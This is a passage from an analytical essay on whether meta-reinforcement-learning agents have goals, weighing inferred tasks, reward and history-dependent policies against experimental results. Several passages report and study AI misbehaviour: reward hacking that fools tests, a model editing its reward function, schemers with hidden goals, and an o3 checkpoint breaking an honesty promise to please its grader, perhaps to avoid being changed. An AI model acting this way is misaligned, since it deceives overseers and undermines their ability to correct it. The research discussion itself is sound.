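Humplik and colleagues built an agent that separates inferring the task from choosing actions, and measured how much the separation helped. A recurrent belief network estimates the task from the history. A policy network then chooses an action based on the current situation and the belief network's last hidden layer, which holds more detail than the final estimate.

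The designers know the true task in every training episode, so they can use it as a label for the belief network. The training penalty is −log b(w), where b(w) is the probability the network assigns to the true task w. In the two-box game, 16 in 17 episodes that begin with two rewards from the left box are Left tasks. The average penalty over those episodes is lowest when the network outputs 16/17 for Left. The network can therefore learn the right probability without anyone calculating it with Bayes' rule.

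They also blocked the policy's gradients, the signals that determine how training changes each weight, from reaching the belief network, so training for reward changes only the policy network. Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran (2025), in *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, defend the same choice for a robot-arm agent. They argue that if policy gradients reach the part that infers the task, its representations become entangled with the current policy and biased towards short-term performance.

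Humplik and colleagues trained most of their agents on 100 tasks and tested them on 1,000 others. One environment was a bandit with 20 arms. Four others used simulated robots. A cheetah had to run at an unknown speed, a rolling robot and a four-legged one each had to find a target on a semicircle, and a rolling robot had to find a target using random rewards that became more likely as it got closer. In all four, the agent with a belief network and task labels beat every agent that trained without labels, including a plain recurrent agent much like RL².

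The labels were only part of the explanation. On the harder puzzle of visiting tiles in a secret order, an agent that used the labels to shape its policy's own layers, with no separate belief network, did worse than the agent that had one. Even the agent with the belief network did not fully generalise to new sequences in the main tests, which left out the hints given in training, although it had about 600 sequences to train on.

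The results of PEARL, the agent that sampled one target on the semicircle per episode, are harder to reconcile with the first view. A single sampled task is the closest that inference can get to an instruction, yet PEARL adapted much more slowly than the agent built by Humplik and colleagues. In early experiments, they also gave their own policy samples from the belief network instead of the full belief, and it performed worse. The agent benefited from the uncertainty in the full belief, which an ordinary goal input doesn't contain.

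These results show that the separation is useful, but not that agents develop it without being designed to. The plain recurrent agents also adapted, but their scores don't show whether they had developed a task variable. Determining that requires experiments on the internal states of agents that weren't built with one.

Blocking the gradients also makes the variable look less like a goal, because training then corrects the belief network only for false estimates, never because the agent received too little reward. The estimate does control where the agent goes, but a belief can do that without being a goal, as when a driver takes another route because she believes a bridge is closed.

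This objection only partly applies to the agent built by Kamienny and colleagues. Its task encoder learns from reward alone, so it keeps whatever helps the agent act well and can ignore the rest of the task description. But the resulting vector may be useful because it is accurate, as when it captures the length of a pole. The defender's best reply is probably to return to the comparison with instructions. If an inferred task is only a belief because it represents where reward lies, then so is a goal input in an agent trained for reward, and retasking that agent would not show that it had a goal either.

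### Moving a task into another episode

The view implies a testable prediction, although the prediction too is a reconstruction. If an inferred task works like an instruction, moving it into another episode should redirect the agent as a new instruction would.

Suppose a robot has found its target at the left end of the semicircle. The experimenter saves the variable that holds its inferred task, starts a new episode with the target at the right end, and replaces the current variable with the saved one. On this view, the robot should head straight for the left end. It should also do this from starting points it never visited in the first episode. Otherwise, the variable might hold only a sequence of movements.

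The belief network recalculates its output at every step, so the experimenter would have to keep the saved variable in place. In many of the agents Humplik and colleagues built, the policy network also has its own memory, so the transplant might fail because the policy was getting the task from there. Using a policy without memory would remove this ambiguity. It would also help to transplant a variable from another episode with the same target, which should change very little, and a random vector of the same size, which should not produce a competent walk to any particular place.

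How much a success would show depends on the agent. In a behavioural foundation model, the designers made z an input, so anyone can copy it from one episode to another. For the agent with two encoders, training has already brought the inferred vector closer to the given one. A plain recurrent network would be the most informative case, but the experimenter first has to find the task variable, and may not be able to move it without also moving the agent's record of its own location.

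A successful transplant would show that the variable controls where the agent goes and is separable from its knowledge of how to get there. It would not show that the destination is the agent's goal, because a robot whose goal is reward would take the same path if it now falsely believed the target was at the left end. Distinguishing the two goals requires the earlier test of changing the stakes, on a robot that has learned a signal for targets that subtract points. If that signal is switched on while the transplanted variable is still in place, a robot whose goal is reward should avoid the left end, while one whose goal is to reach the target should still go there.

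## The view that the inferred task is a belief and reward is the goal

An adapting agent may open the left box in one episode and the right box in the next. On the reward view, its goal is to get as much reward as possible in both episodes, but it has learned different things about where the reward is. This describes the ideal agent in the hidden-task model exactly, but it may not describe trained networks.

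A network that adapts to thousands of tasks could have a separate goal for each. One argument for the view is that training would instead favour a single goal, because it would strengthen that goal in every task where it applied. *Fitness-Seekers*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes this argument about models that pursue success in training for its own sake. It also applies the argument to *schemers*, which pursue such success only to serve a hidden long-term goal. The argument therefore favours one goal over many, but it doesn't show that the goal is reward.

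### A network with memory and one without

The writer Gwern Branwen gives a more specific argument in the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, using an example he credits to the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick. In the example, two networks each choose between the left and right arms of a slot machine. Both learn by REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes an action more likely if reward followed it.

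One network has no input and no memory. It learns to pull the left arm because that arm gives a reward of 1 and the right arm gives none. After training stops, the rewards swap, but the network keeps pulling left because no information about the swap can reach it. If training resumes, it unlearns the old choice slowly. The network has learned an action that used to be rewarded, and Branwen agrees that it is not trying to get reward.

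The other network is recurrent and receives the history of its rewards. After the swap it pulls left perhaps five times, gets nothing, and then abruptly starts pulling right, although its weights are frozen. Switching after five failures is reasonable if the rewards are partly random. If one arm gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, five failures in a row are just enough to overcome prior odds of 1,000 to 1 against a swap.

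Branwen concludes that the recurrent network has learned a second reinforcement-learning algorithm inside the first. This second algorithm estimates the probability that a swap has happened and picks the arm with the higher expected reward. REINFORCE does not do this, but he argues that a training process can produce abilities that the process itself lacks. For example, evolution cannot plan, yet it produced people who plan how to win at Go. So an agent might plan for reward even if the algorithm that trained it never does.

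That last step is sound, but Branwen says the two networks train in the same way, which overlooks Sharkey's condition that training must cover a range of tasks. If the left arm gave the reward in every training episode, a network with or without a memory could earn the maximum by always pulling left. The recurrent network must also have trained on games where either arm might give the reward.

The network may also not need to estimate anything. Branwen himself points out that a one-line rule, which keeps or changes the last action depending on the sum of past rewards, could replace the recurrent network with a tiny fraction of the computation. If the rule switches arms at the same point as the network, the switch does not show whether the network is making an estimate or following such a rule.

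### Turner's case against reward as the goal

Branwen was answering Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, who argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning generally does not produce agents whose main goal is reward. Turner's reason is that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is dealing with rubbish and bins at the time, so training strengthens its ability to spot rubbish, grasp it and find the bin, but doesn't strengthen any computations concerned with the button.

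Turner argues that if the robot later discovers how the button works, it will already care about putting rubbish away. It can predict that pressing the button would train it to press more often and so put away less rubbish, which gives it a reason to leave the button alone.

One reply is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours agents that seek reward, the goal or red objects. He adds that evolution selected for passing on genes without producing animals that aim to pass them on.

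Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses "reward but no task completion" over "task completion but no reward". In his example, the agent chooses between the reward of eating pizza without the pizza and the pizza without the reward. An agent can meet this definition without explicitly representing reward. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient training, in which the algorithm adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, without using a model to predict their consequences.

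### Where they disagree

The 2023 limit does not settle the dispute, because REINFORCE is a model-free policy-gradient algorithm, and Branwen chose his example to show that even this kind of training can produce an agent that optimises reward. The two agree about the network without memory, and Turner, like Branwen, says that reward can be an agent's goal.

Branwen and Turner disagree partly about what "optimising reward" means. Branwen requires only that the network change its choices to collect more reward when conditions change. Turner also requires the agent to prefer reward to whatever normally comes with it. The slot-machine example cannot test for that preference, because nothing comes with the reward and there is no task apart from getting it. The recurrent network could therefore be optimising reward in Branwen's sense, but whether it would do so in Turner's sense is unknown.

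The remaining disagreement is about which agents training tends to produce. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on the essay that once a system understands the world well, it will usually get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour systems that choose this way. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, added that even a small difference in reward is enough for this, and that when human raters supply the reward, an agent can almost always do slightly better by working out what will impress them.

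This argument is strongest for agents trained on many tasks, because any aim specific to one task, such as opening the left box, fails when the task changes. Turner himself makes a similar point, allowing that a broad curriculum might strengthen thinking about reward, which helps with both mazes and sonnets, whereas skill with mazes helps only in mazes. But he notes that such training selects equally hard for doing the rewarded activities. The reward view can rule out aims that sometimes fail in training, but not one that coincides with reward in every training task.

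### Using reward as information

Suppose each full box contains a coin, and an agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it takes a coin. It cannot see the coins, only a display that shows the reward. One such agent wants a high number on the display. Another wants coins and uses the display to find out where they are, much as a driver reads a fuel gauge without caring about the needle. The two agents behave identically throughout training.

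| What the experimenter changes | Agent that wants a high number | Agent that wants coins |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps the contents of the boxes | Switches after a few failures | Switches after a few failures |
| Hides the display from the start | Guesses | Guesses |
| Hides the display after the agent has found the better box | Keeps opening that box | Keeps opening that box |
| Switches the display off for good and tells the agent | Has no reason to prefer either box | Keeps opening the box with more coins |
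| Makes the display pay out for the wrong box, without telling the agent | Follows the display | Follows the display |
| Makes the same change and tells the agent | Follows the display | Follows the coins |

Branwen's swap is in the top row, where the two agents do the same thing. They behave differently only under the two changes that the agent knows about. Altering the reward signal is not enough by itself to tell the agents apart, because an agent that uses the signal as evidence will also follow false evidence.

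Neuroscientists have separately studied reward as a source of information. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* models mice that choose between routes to two ports, each with its own chance of giving a reward. In a network model of the task, a reward at one port raised the estimated value of that port and lowered the value of the other. A rule that only strengthens rewarded actions would leave the other port's value unchanged, but the result makes sense if a reward is evidence about which port is currently the good one. The network reproduced the mice's different responses to rewarded and unrewarded trials only when the researchers gave it the observation on rewarded steps and a row of zeros on all other steps. The mice presumably also wanted the reward. A reward can be both evidence and something the animal wants, so finding that it is evidence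 does not settle whether the animal wants it.

"Reward" is also ambiguous. It can mean the numerical signal the agent receives or the outcome the reward function scores. In the comments on Turner's later post, *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, one reader explains that when he says a model wants reward, he means it does things an untampered reward function would score highly. Such a model would write code to fool a test but would not overwrite its stored score.

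Turner says that this kind of cheating is common in language models and that his thesis was only about the signal. To support that thesis, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged its model Claude towards editing its own reward function, and Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is evidence against Claude caring mainly about the signal, but much weaker evidence on whether it cares mainly about the outcomes a reward function scores.

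If the constant goal is the outcome, the reward view becomes more like the view that the inferred task is the goal. The agent's constant goal is then "do whatever this task rewards", and the inferred task specifies what that is. Both views agree that an agent in the Left task is trying to open the left box, but they disagree about whether that is a goal in its own right or a means to one.

### Taking the signal away

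In several experiments, agents adapted less well when the reward signal was removed. Wang and colleagues' recurrent network fell to chance on its bandit tasks. *Vintix* (2025) describes a transformer trained on records of improving behaviour across simulated robot tasks. A version trained without the rewards improved more slowly on robot-arm tasks and ended up worse. These results suggest that the agents use the signal to adapt, but an agent that wanted coins rather than reward would also do worse without it, because it would no longer know where the coins were.

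Withholding the signal after the agent has worked out its task would be more informative. An absent signal is not evidence against the left box, so any agent that understood this would carry on as before. But a trained network that has always received a number, with zero always meaning failure, may mistake a blank input for a run of empty boxes and switch boxes, whatever it values. The researcher would have to train the network with an input that means "reward not shown", and then with another that means "no further rewards". Only the second input gives the two kinds of agent different reasons to act.

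Language models can improve at a task when reward is used to sort their examples. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024), models guessed labels for texts and then learned from their own past guesses. They learned only when a reward signal was present, but the simplest method worked only when the prompt included just the successful guesses. The experimenters had already used the reward to choose those examples, so the model could improve by imitating them.

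An agent that pursued reward should also learn from failures. In the two-box game, an empty box shifts the odds as much as a full one. The comparison with language models is a little unfair, because when there are many possible labels, a wrong guess rules out only one. Still, when the model was shown a random selection of past episodes, including failures, it kept only part of its ability to learn.

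### Changing the signal separately from the outcome

If a language model's goal were to make the number labelled "Reward" in its prompt high, flipping the numbers should lead it to copy its worst attempts. Kwon and colleagues found that flipping them barely affected improvement. They also measured how often one model repeated particular attempts. Without rewards, it repeated the best attempt in its prompt in 1.8% of its outputs and the worst in 3.1%. With the true rewards added, it repeated the best in 3.0% and the worst in 2.5%. The reward view predicts a shift in this direction, but Kwon and colleagues estimate that the effect of the rewards was only about 14% as large as the effect of showing the model an attempt.

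This is weak evidence that these models pursue the number in the prompt, and it leaves open whether they pursue the reward they were trained on. Wang and colleagues' network receives as input the same number that training maximised, but for a language model the number in the prompt is text, and the rewards that shaped its weights came from a grader that may never appear in its input.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI studied the training reward instead, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They wanted to change what a model believed its grader rewarded and see whether its behaviour changed to match.

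Højmark and colleagues' early attempts ran into the problem with the coins. They trained each version of a model to please a particular authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, and then gave each version new beliefs about what one authority preferred. Behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever authority the new belief concerned. For example, the version that aimed to please the leadership learned that EU law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and adopted the style. They call this *belief transfer*. A model that serves its users could likewise follow the grader's preferences because it takes them as evidence of what users want.

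They solved this by giving the model two opposing beliefs. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. They then measured how often the first copy uses a given style minus how often the second does. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, never what AI models do, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. On short coding tasks, the measure correctly identified which authority each specially trained version was trying to please.

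They then applied the method to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during capabilities training that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership preferred honesty. When the documents reversed those preferences, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The change in belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late checkpoint and by about 2 in the early one.

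This is the best evidence here for the reward view, because the model's behaviour followed its beliefs about reward even when they conflicted with what its developers wanted. The 9% result resembles Turner's test, since the model usually gave up on completing its task to do something it believed the grader would reward. But Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents also drew attention to honesty in general, which may explain some of that drop. Both conditions lowered the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises.

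The experiment also doesn't show that the model values reward for its own sake. A model might please its grader to avoid being changed, and the method does not distinguish this from wanting approval as an end in itself. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested. They changed the model's beliefs by further training, so their result concerns what reward-based training produces and provides little evidence about whether adapting within a prompt requires reward as a goal.

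### The instruction as a clue to reward

If an adapting agent's goal is reward, a goal input may be just another clue to where the reward is. Branwen notes that if the recurrent network had an input showing which arm gave reward, it would learn to use that input, and could then change arms after a swap without a single failure. An observer could easily think, mistakenly, that the network was obeying an instruction.

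The same could be true of the agent told to walk to a square in the dark room. In training, the named square always gave the reward. When a user names a new square, the agent may update only its belief about where the reward is, while its goal stays the same. This would weaken the argument from retasking, because the destination would be part of the agent's knowledge rather than its goal.

However, the plain goal-conditioned agent, π(a | s, g), has no memory and no reward input. If the experimenter names one corner and rewards the opposite one, the agent will walk to the named corner every time, just as the network without memory kept pulling the left arm. The rewards explain why it learned to follow g, but they don't affect what it does now. By Branwen's own standard, this agent is not pursuing reward, so the argument from retasking still holds for it.

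The reward view is stronger for an agent that has a goal input, a memory and a reward signal. An experimenter can tell such an agent to go to one square but reward it for reaching another over several episodes. If the agent abandons the named square, it was treating the instruction as evidence about reward. If it keeps going to the named square, that square may be its goal, or it may be a reward-seeker that has learned to trust instructions completely. This second outcome is a real possibility, because at least one trained agent has kept following a bad guide even though it could see its own rewards.

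Training the agent on unreliable instructions would teach it to doubt them, but its later behaviour would partly reflect that training rather than what it valued before. The experimenter could instead tell the agent that the named square no longer gives reward, but this works only if the agent can understand the message. A language model might, whereas a recurrent network trained only on mazes could find out only by walking to the square and getting no reward.

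## The view that fast adaptation shows only a policy that depends on history

On the first two views, an adapting agent has a goal, though the views differ on what it is. On the third, fast adaptation is no reason to think the agent has a goal at all. An agent that cannot observe which task it is in has to choose its actions based on its history, so any good policy will look like learning.

### A learning algorithm inside a network

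In 2020 Adam Scholl wrote an online post about an interview with Botvinick, then director of neuroscience research at DeepMind. Botvinick's group had trained a recurrent network by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks. The network's performance kept improving after its weights were fixed, and the group concluded that the network contained a second reinforcement-learning algorithm. In Scholl's summary, this result requires only a memory, training by reinforcement learning, and a series of similar inputs.

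One experiment Scholl described used a bandit whose payoffs alternated between stable and volatile periods. The network learned faster in the volatile periods, as people do, and its learning rate ended up very different from that of the algorithm that had trained it. Scholl thought this was a fairly clear example of *mesa-optimization*, in which training produces a system that is itself an optimiser. This alarmed him because such a system might pursue something its designers did not intend.

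Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that this was "extremely basic RL theory". In a bandit problem, the agent cannot see which machine pays best, so the best policy has to keep track of past rewards and use them. Reinforcement learning tends to find good policies. Anyone who accepts both points should have predicted the result, and so has no reason to change their mind on seeing it. For Shah, the network's use of past rewards is no different from a Pong-playing program's use of the ball's position to choose its next move.

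The change in learning rate has a similar explanation. An agent with odds of 16 to 1 for Left needs three failures before it should switch boxes if the task never changes. If there is a 10% chance before each turn that someone has swapped the boxes' contents, it needs only two, because the evidence from its earlier rewards may be out of date. A policy that does well in both stable and volatile periods will therefore react faster in the volatile ones, whatever mechanism it uses.

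### Learning and searching

Scholl and Shah disagreed less than this exchange suggests. Shah accepted that the network learns through changes in its activations, and thought it reasonable to describe this either as conditioning on observations or as a separate learning algorithm. But he denied that the experiments showed that the network's weights encode a search procedure. Evan Hubinger, a co-author of an earlier paper on mesa-optimization, agreed that the results revealed nothing about the network's internal structure. That paper had left open whether existing systems search, because it is hard to tell.

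Here, an agent *learns* if its experience in a task makes it better at that task. It *searches* if it considers several actions or plans and picks the one that scores best against some objective. A chess program can search without learning during the game, while the agent that keeps a tally in the two-box game learns without searching.

Learning doesn't require an objective in the world either. Abram Demski, who wrote a follow-up to the discussion, imagined a program that predicts the weather in a place where rain is more likely to continue the longer it has lasted. The program gets better at predicting rain as a wet spell goes on, even though its weights are fixed. It is only applying the same model of the weather to a longer record, though it may seem to be learning a "rainy task".

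Evidence that an agent searches would be good evidence that it has a goal, because searching requires scoring options by some standard. But an agent can represent a goal without searching. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski contrasts systems that search through options with controllers such as thermostats. A controller need not explicitly represent a utility function (a score for each outcome), so an observer may have to infer one, and there may be no single correct choice. Yet a thermostat with a dial has a setting for its target temperature, and anyone can change that setting without altering the rest of the device. Shah and Hubinger's point about search therefore doesn't settle the question about goals.

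Scholl had two replies. The first was that researchers had tested whether a similar network planned ahead using a model of its environment, and concluded that it did. In a test of this kind, the left door might usually lead to a red room and the right door to a blue one. On one turn, the left door leads to the blue room instead, where the agent finds a reward. An agent that just repeats rewarded actions will choose the left door again, while one that plans will choose the right door, because it leads to the blue room more often.

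However, an agent that cannot plan might also choose the right door. Over thousands of episodes with the same two doors, it could have learned to switch doors whenever a surprise leads to a reward. Such a test rules out the simplest kind of habit, but not a more complicated rule that depends on history.

Scholl's other reply pointed to a proposal by Botvinick's group that the dopamine system trains a second learning algorithm in the prefrontal cortex in much the same way. If the proposal is right and the prefrontal cortex searches, this kind of training has produced search at least once. That would be a reason to expect search in more capable networks, but it would not show that a network playing bandits is searching.

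### A rule with no goal in it

Another commenter, Nevan Wichers, suggested that the network might simply pick the image that gave the most reward over the last ten steps, and occasionally pick one at random. An even shorter rule is to repeat a choice that was recently rewarded and otherwise switch. In the two-box game, this could mean opening the same box until it is empty twice in a row, then changing to the other. The agent needs to remember only which box it is using and whether that box was empty last time.

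Over 12 turns, an agent following this rule earns 8.36 on average, compared with 6 for guessing and 8.80 for the best possible policy. If someone swaps the contents of the boxes, the agent stops choosing the newly bad box after about three turns on average. An observer might well say that the agent had worked out its task and was now trying to open the left box.

But the agent has no estimate of the task and no record of what it is trying to achieve. If the experimenter announces that each reward will now subtract a point, the agent will behave as before, because the rule has no part that the announcement could change. The designer chose the rule to get rewards, so it serves a purpose without representing a goal.

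Networks sometimes learn rules like this. Ran Wei (2023), in *The Uniqueness of Agent Beliefs in Meta and Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, discusses research finding that meta-RL agents may learn a heuristic instead of an adaptive strategy when the task is too complex, the environment is too uncertain or training is too short.

### Playing almost perfectly

One reply to Wichers was that the trained networks do better than such rules. Researchers found that the networks performed almost as well as Bayes-optimal agents. The short rule does worse because, even after hundreds of turns, it leaves the better box whenever that box is empty twice in a row. Its average reward settles at about 0.75 per turn, while that of an agent that uses all its experience approaches 0.8.

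This reply works well against Wichers's particular rule but less well against the third view. In the two-box game, the agent that keeps a tally plays perfectly, and its tally works as a task belief. Nothing else in the agent could serve as a separate goal, because the instruction to open the likelier box is built into how it uses the tally.

A lookup table that lists the best action after every possible history could also play longer or more complicated games perfectly. Since the table determines the agent's own choices, it only needs to distinguish sequences of full and empty boxes. A game of 10 turns needs 1,023 entries, which is easy to store, but a game of 50 turns needs more than 10¹⁵.

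No network could store a table that large for every game it plays, so one that does well in long games must treat many histories alike. The obvious way is to group histories that lead to the same task belief. Near-perfect play in long and varied games is therefore decent evidence that the agent has something like a task belief. It is much weaker evidence that the agent has a goal, because a network that has always used its beliefs to get the same reward can map those beliefs directly to actions.

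Ortega and colleagues write only that meta-trained agents behave "as if" they had a probabilistic model. The same caution applies to goals. An agent can behave as if it were weighing outcomes because training has already found the actions that such weighing would lead it to choose.

### One set of choices, two explanations

Even if an agent has beliefs and goals, its choices may not reveal which is which. Suppose an agent chooses between A and B by scoring each option as the reward it expects plus how much it likes the option. One agent expects a reward of 0.8 from A and 0.2 from B and has no liking for either, so A scores 0.6 higher. Another gives reward no weight but likes A by 0.6 and B not at all, so A again scores 0.6 higher. The first agent wants reward and believes A gives more of it, while the second wants A itself. If their choices are noisy but depend only on the difference between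 the scores, the two agents will choose A equally often.

Adaptation may not distinguish the two agents. The first will give up on A if it keeps failing, but the second might too, because likings can change with experience. A person may go back to a café because she expects good coffee, or because several good cups have made her fond of the place. In either case, a few bad cups might send her elsewhere.

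Suppose A and B are the left and right boxes of the two-box game. If b is the first agent's probability for the Left task, A's expected reward exceeds B's by:

0.6(2b − 1)

This is 0.6 when the agent is certain that A is better, zero when it is undecided, and negative when B looks better. The second agent has a liking for A that rises and falls with experience by the same formula, so it makes the same choice as the first agent after every possible history. The first agent has a fixed goal and a changing belief, as on the reward view, while the second has a changing goal, as on the view that the inferred task is the goal. Their choices alone therefore give an observer no reason to favour one explanation over the other, however long the observer watches.

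Wei points out that different combinations of a reward function and a model of the world can produce the same behaviour, so even unlimited data may not be enough to identify which combination an agent has. By contrast, he shows that an agent that only makes predictions is optimal only if its model is correct. For example, a predictor scores worse if it gives Left a probability of 0.6 when it should be 0.94, but an agent that opens the left box at either probability gets the same reward.

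### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour isn't enough to identify its preferences. They model behaviour as a policy π that a *planner* p produces from a reward function R, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes all of the agent's rationality and biases.

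They then prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is short because one such planner produces the observed policy whatever the reward function is. Observing the agent in more environments does not necessarily help identify its reward function. They write about human preferences, but the mathematics also applies to other agents, and to policies that depend on history if the state includes the whole history.

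Applied to the agent with the tally, their argument allows at least four explanations:

- It wants rewards and chooses well.
- It wants nothing and follows a fixed policy.
- It wants to perform exactly the actions it performs.
- It wants to *avoid* those actions and always does the opposite of what it wants.

The last three explanations are absurd but simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Anyone who can write down the policy can turn it into one of the absurd explanations with a few more lines of code, so these are always close to the simplest available. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also adds very little code.

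They also argue, less formally, that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify all of the person's biases. This matters less for an agent that plays the two-box game perfectly. "It wants rewards and chooses well" is also a very short explanation, so the sensible and absurd accounts of that agent are about equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result also differs from Wei's. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows how the environment works, and ask how to split an agent's behaviour into a reward and a planner. Wei's ambiguity is between the agent's reward and its model of the world, which is closer to the problem of telling goals from beliefs. The two are related, though, because Armstrong and Mindermann count false beliefs among the reasons people act irrationally, and the planner would have to include those beliefs.

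### What extra assumptions can do

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers reward functions from behaviour, deals with this ambiguity by adding assumptions. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it can explain any behaviour. They propose a setting in which the experimenter can change the layout of a maze and see what the agent does. This can remove much of the ambiguity, but only if the agent acts optimally. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that every inverse reinforcement learning method needs a model of how the agent's policy relates to its reward function. They work out how wrong that model can be before it leads to false conclusions about the reward.

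An assumption about likings would help with A and B. Reliable news of a swap should change the choice of the agent that wants reward, but not of the one that has grown fond of A, unless its likings also respond to such news. A defender of the second explanation can always add that they do, but each addition makes the likings stranger. Rejecting very strange likings is sensible, but it is still an assumption about what goals are like. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observers have to make such assumptions because they cannot derive them from behaviour alone.

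It also helps to know the goal in advance, because the experimenter can then vary it and see what the agent knows. If the agent infers its task, the experimenter has to work out both the goal and what the agent knows. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if a goal-conditioned agent does well enough at a sufficiently varied set of simple goals, an observer can work out a model of its environment from its policy. The proof assumes that the agent can see the full state of the environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that cannot. These results show that the policy contains information about the environment, but not that the network stores it separately from the goal.

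Knowing that an agent has a world model also doesn't make its behaviour fully predictable. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that a world model guides the agent, and derives limits on how well we can predict what the agent will do in a new environment from its past behaviour.

Attributing goals to an agent can still help predict its behaviour, even if the explanation doesn't match how the agent works inside. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, but also describes how inferred reward functions have successfully guided self-driving vehicles through unfamiliar environments.

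Adaptation alone does not reveal a goal, as the third view holds, but that is no reason to think a goal is absent. If adaptation is "only" conditioning on observations, so is following an instruction, although an experimenter can change an instruction without changing anything else.

### Where the three views disagree

The three views can agree about how well an agent adapts. They have different expectations about four other questions.

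| Question | The inferred task is the goal | The inferred task is a belief and reward is the goal | Adaptation shows only a history-dependent policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do the agent's internal states encode? | A task that directs the rest of the agent | How likely each task is, with a constant aim of getting reward | Whatever helps to choose the next action, perhaps only a tally |
| Do instruction and inference share a representation? | Yes, and it directs behaviour | Possibly, since both are evidence about reward | They need not |
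| Which signal wins when instruction and reward conflict? | Whichever one sets the inferred task | Reward, unless the agent fully trusts the instruction | Whichever one training taught the agent to follow |
| Do inferred objectives guide planning? | Yes, the agent plans how to achieve them | Yes, as information about how to get reward | The agent may not plan at all |

Researchers can investigate the first two questions by examining and changing a network's internal states, which gives them information that behaviour does not. Conflicts between signals are harder to interpret, because researchers are still observing behaviour, which may reflect how reliable each signal was in training. Planning is the biggest challenge for the third view. If an agent works out the objective of an unfamiliar environment and then finds a new route to it, a rule learned for familiar tasks is a much less plausible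 explanation.

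## What the internal states of trained agents encode about the task

Two agents can make the same choice after every possible history and still work differently inside. To tell them apart, researchers often start with a *probe*, a small extra network trained to predict something about the task from the agent's internal activity. In the two-box game, a probe might predict the probability that the left box is better. If it succeeds on new episodes, the activity contains that information, and researchers say they can decode it. This doesn't show that the agent uses the information, which is usually harder to establish.

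### Comparing networks with an ideal agent

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 14 small tasks whose ideal solutions they could calculate. Ten were prediction tasks, such as giving the probability of heads for a coin with an unknown bias. The other four were bandit tasks with two machines. They trained ten networks on each task, with episodes of 20 steps.

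The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal agents. On the prediction tasks, they gave nearly the same probabilities as the ideal agents. On the bandit tasks, Mikulik and colleagues compared rewards instead of actions, because more than one policy can be optimal, and found almost no difference. The networks behaved differently from one another early in training but converged on the ideal behaviour.

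Comparing the network's internal states with those of an ideal agent was harder. In a bandit task where each pull either wins or loses, an ideal agent needs only four numbers, the wins and losses on each of the two machines. The network's memory has 512 numbers. To find out whether the two hold the same information, Mikulik and colleagues used a test from computer science called *simulation*, which checks whether one system's states can be translated into the other's.

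Suppose two people keep score of the same game. One writes down every result in order, and the other keeps only the totals. The first can work out the totals from the list, but the second can't recover the list from the totals, because different lists can give the same totals.

Mikulik and colleagues tested whether the recurrent network's memory and the ideal agent's counts could each be translated into the other. They trained a small network to turn the memory into counts, gave those counts to the ideal agent, and checked whether its output matched the recurrent network's. They then did the reverse, turning the counts into a memory state and implanting it in the recurrent network. The first translation worked well on both kinds of task, but with the second, the outputs did not always match. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the recurrent networks keep distinctions that don't affect their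 output, as Ortega and colleagues had warned they might.

The implants may also have made the networks look slightly worse than they were, because they set only the two to four main components of the memory and fixed the rest, which accounted for 3% to 12% of its variation, at its average. Still, the networks clearly stored the information an ideal belief about the task requires, along with some unnecessary information.

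How far this carries over to larger problems is uncertain. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) recommended acceptance but thought that tasks with exact solutions were fundamentally different from problems of real significance.

The prediction tasks also make it harder to treat such a state as a goal. A network that predicts coin tosses has nothing to achieve, like Demski's imagined weather program, but it develops the same kind of internal record as a network that plays bandit games.

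### Why decoding is not enough

Mikulik and colleagues also tested untrained networks with random weights. On the bandits, the translation from memory to counts was often about as accurate for these networks as for the trained ones. An untrained network has not learned to choose the machine that pays more, so it can't be using the counts to play well.

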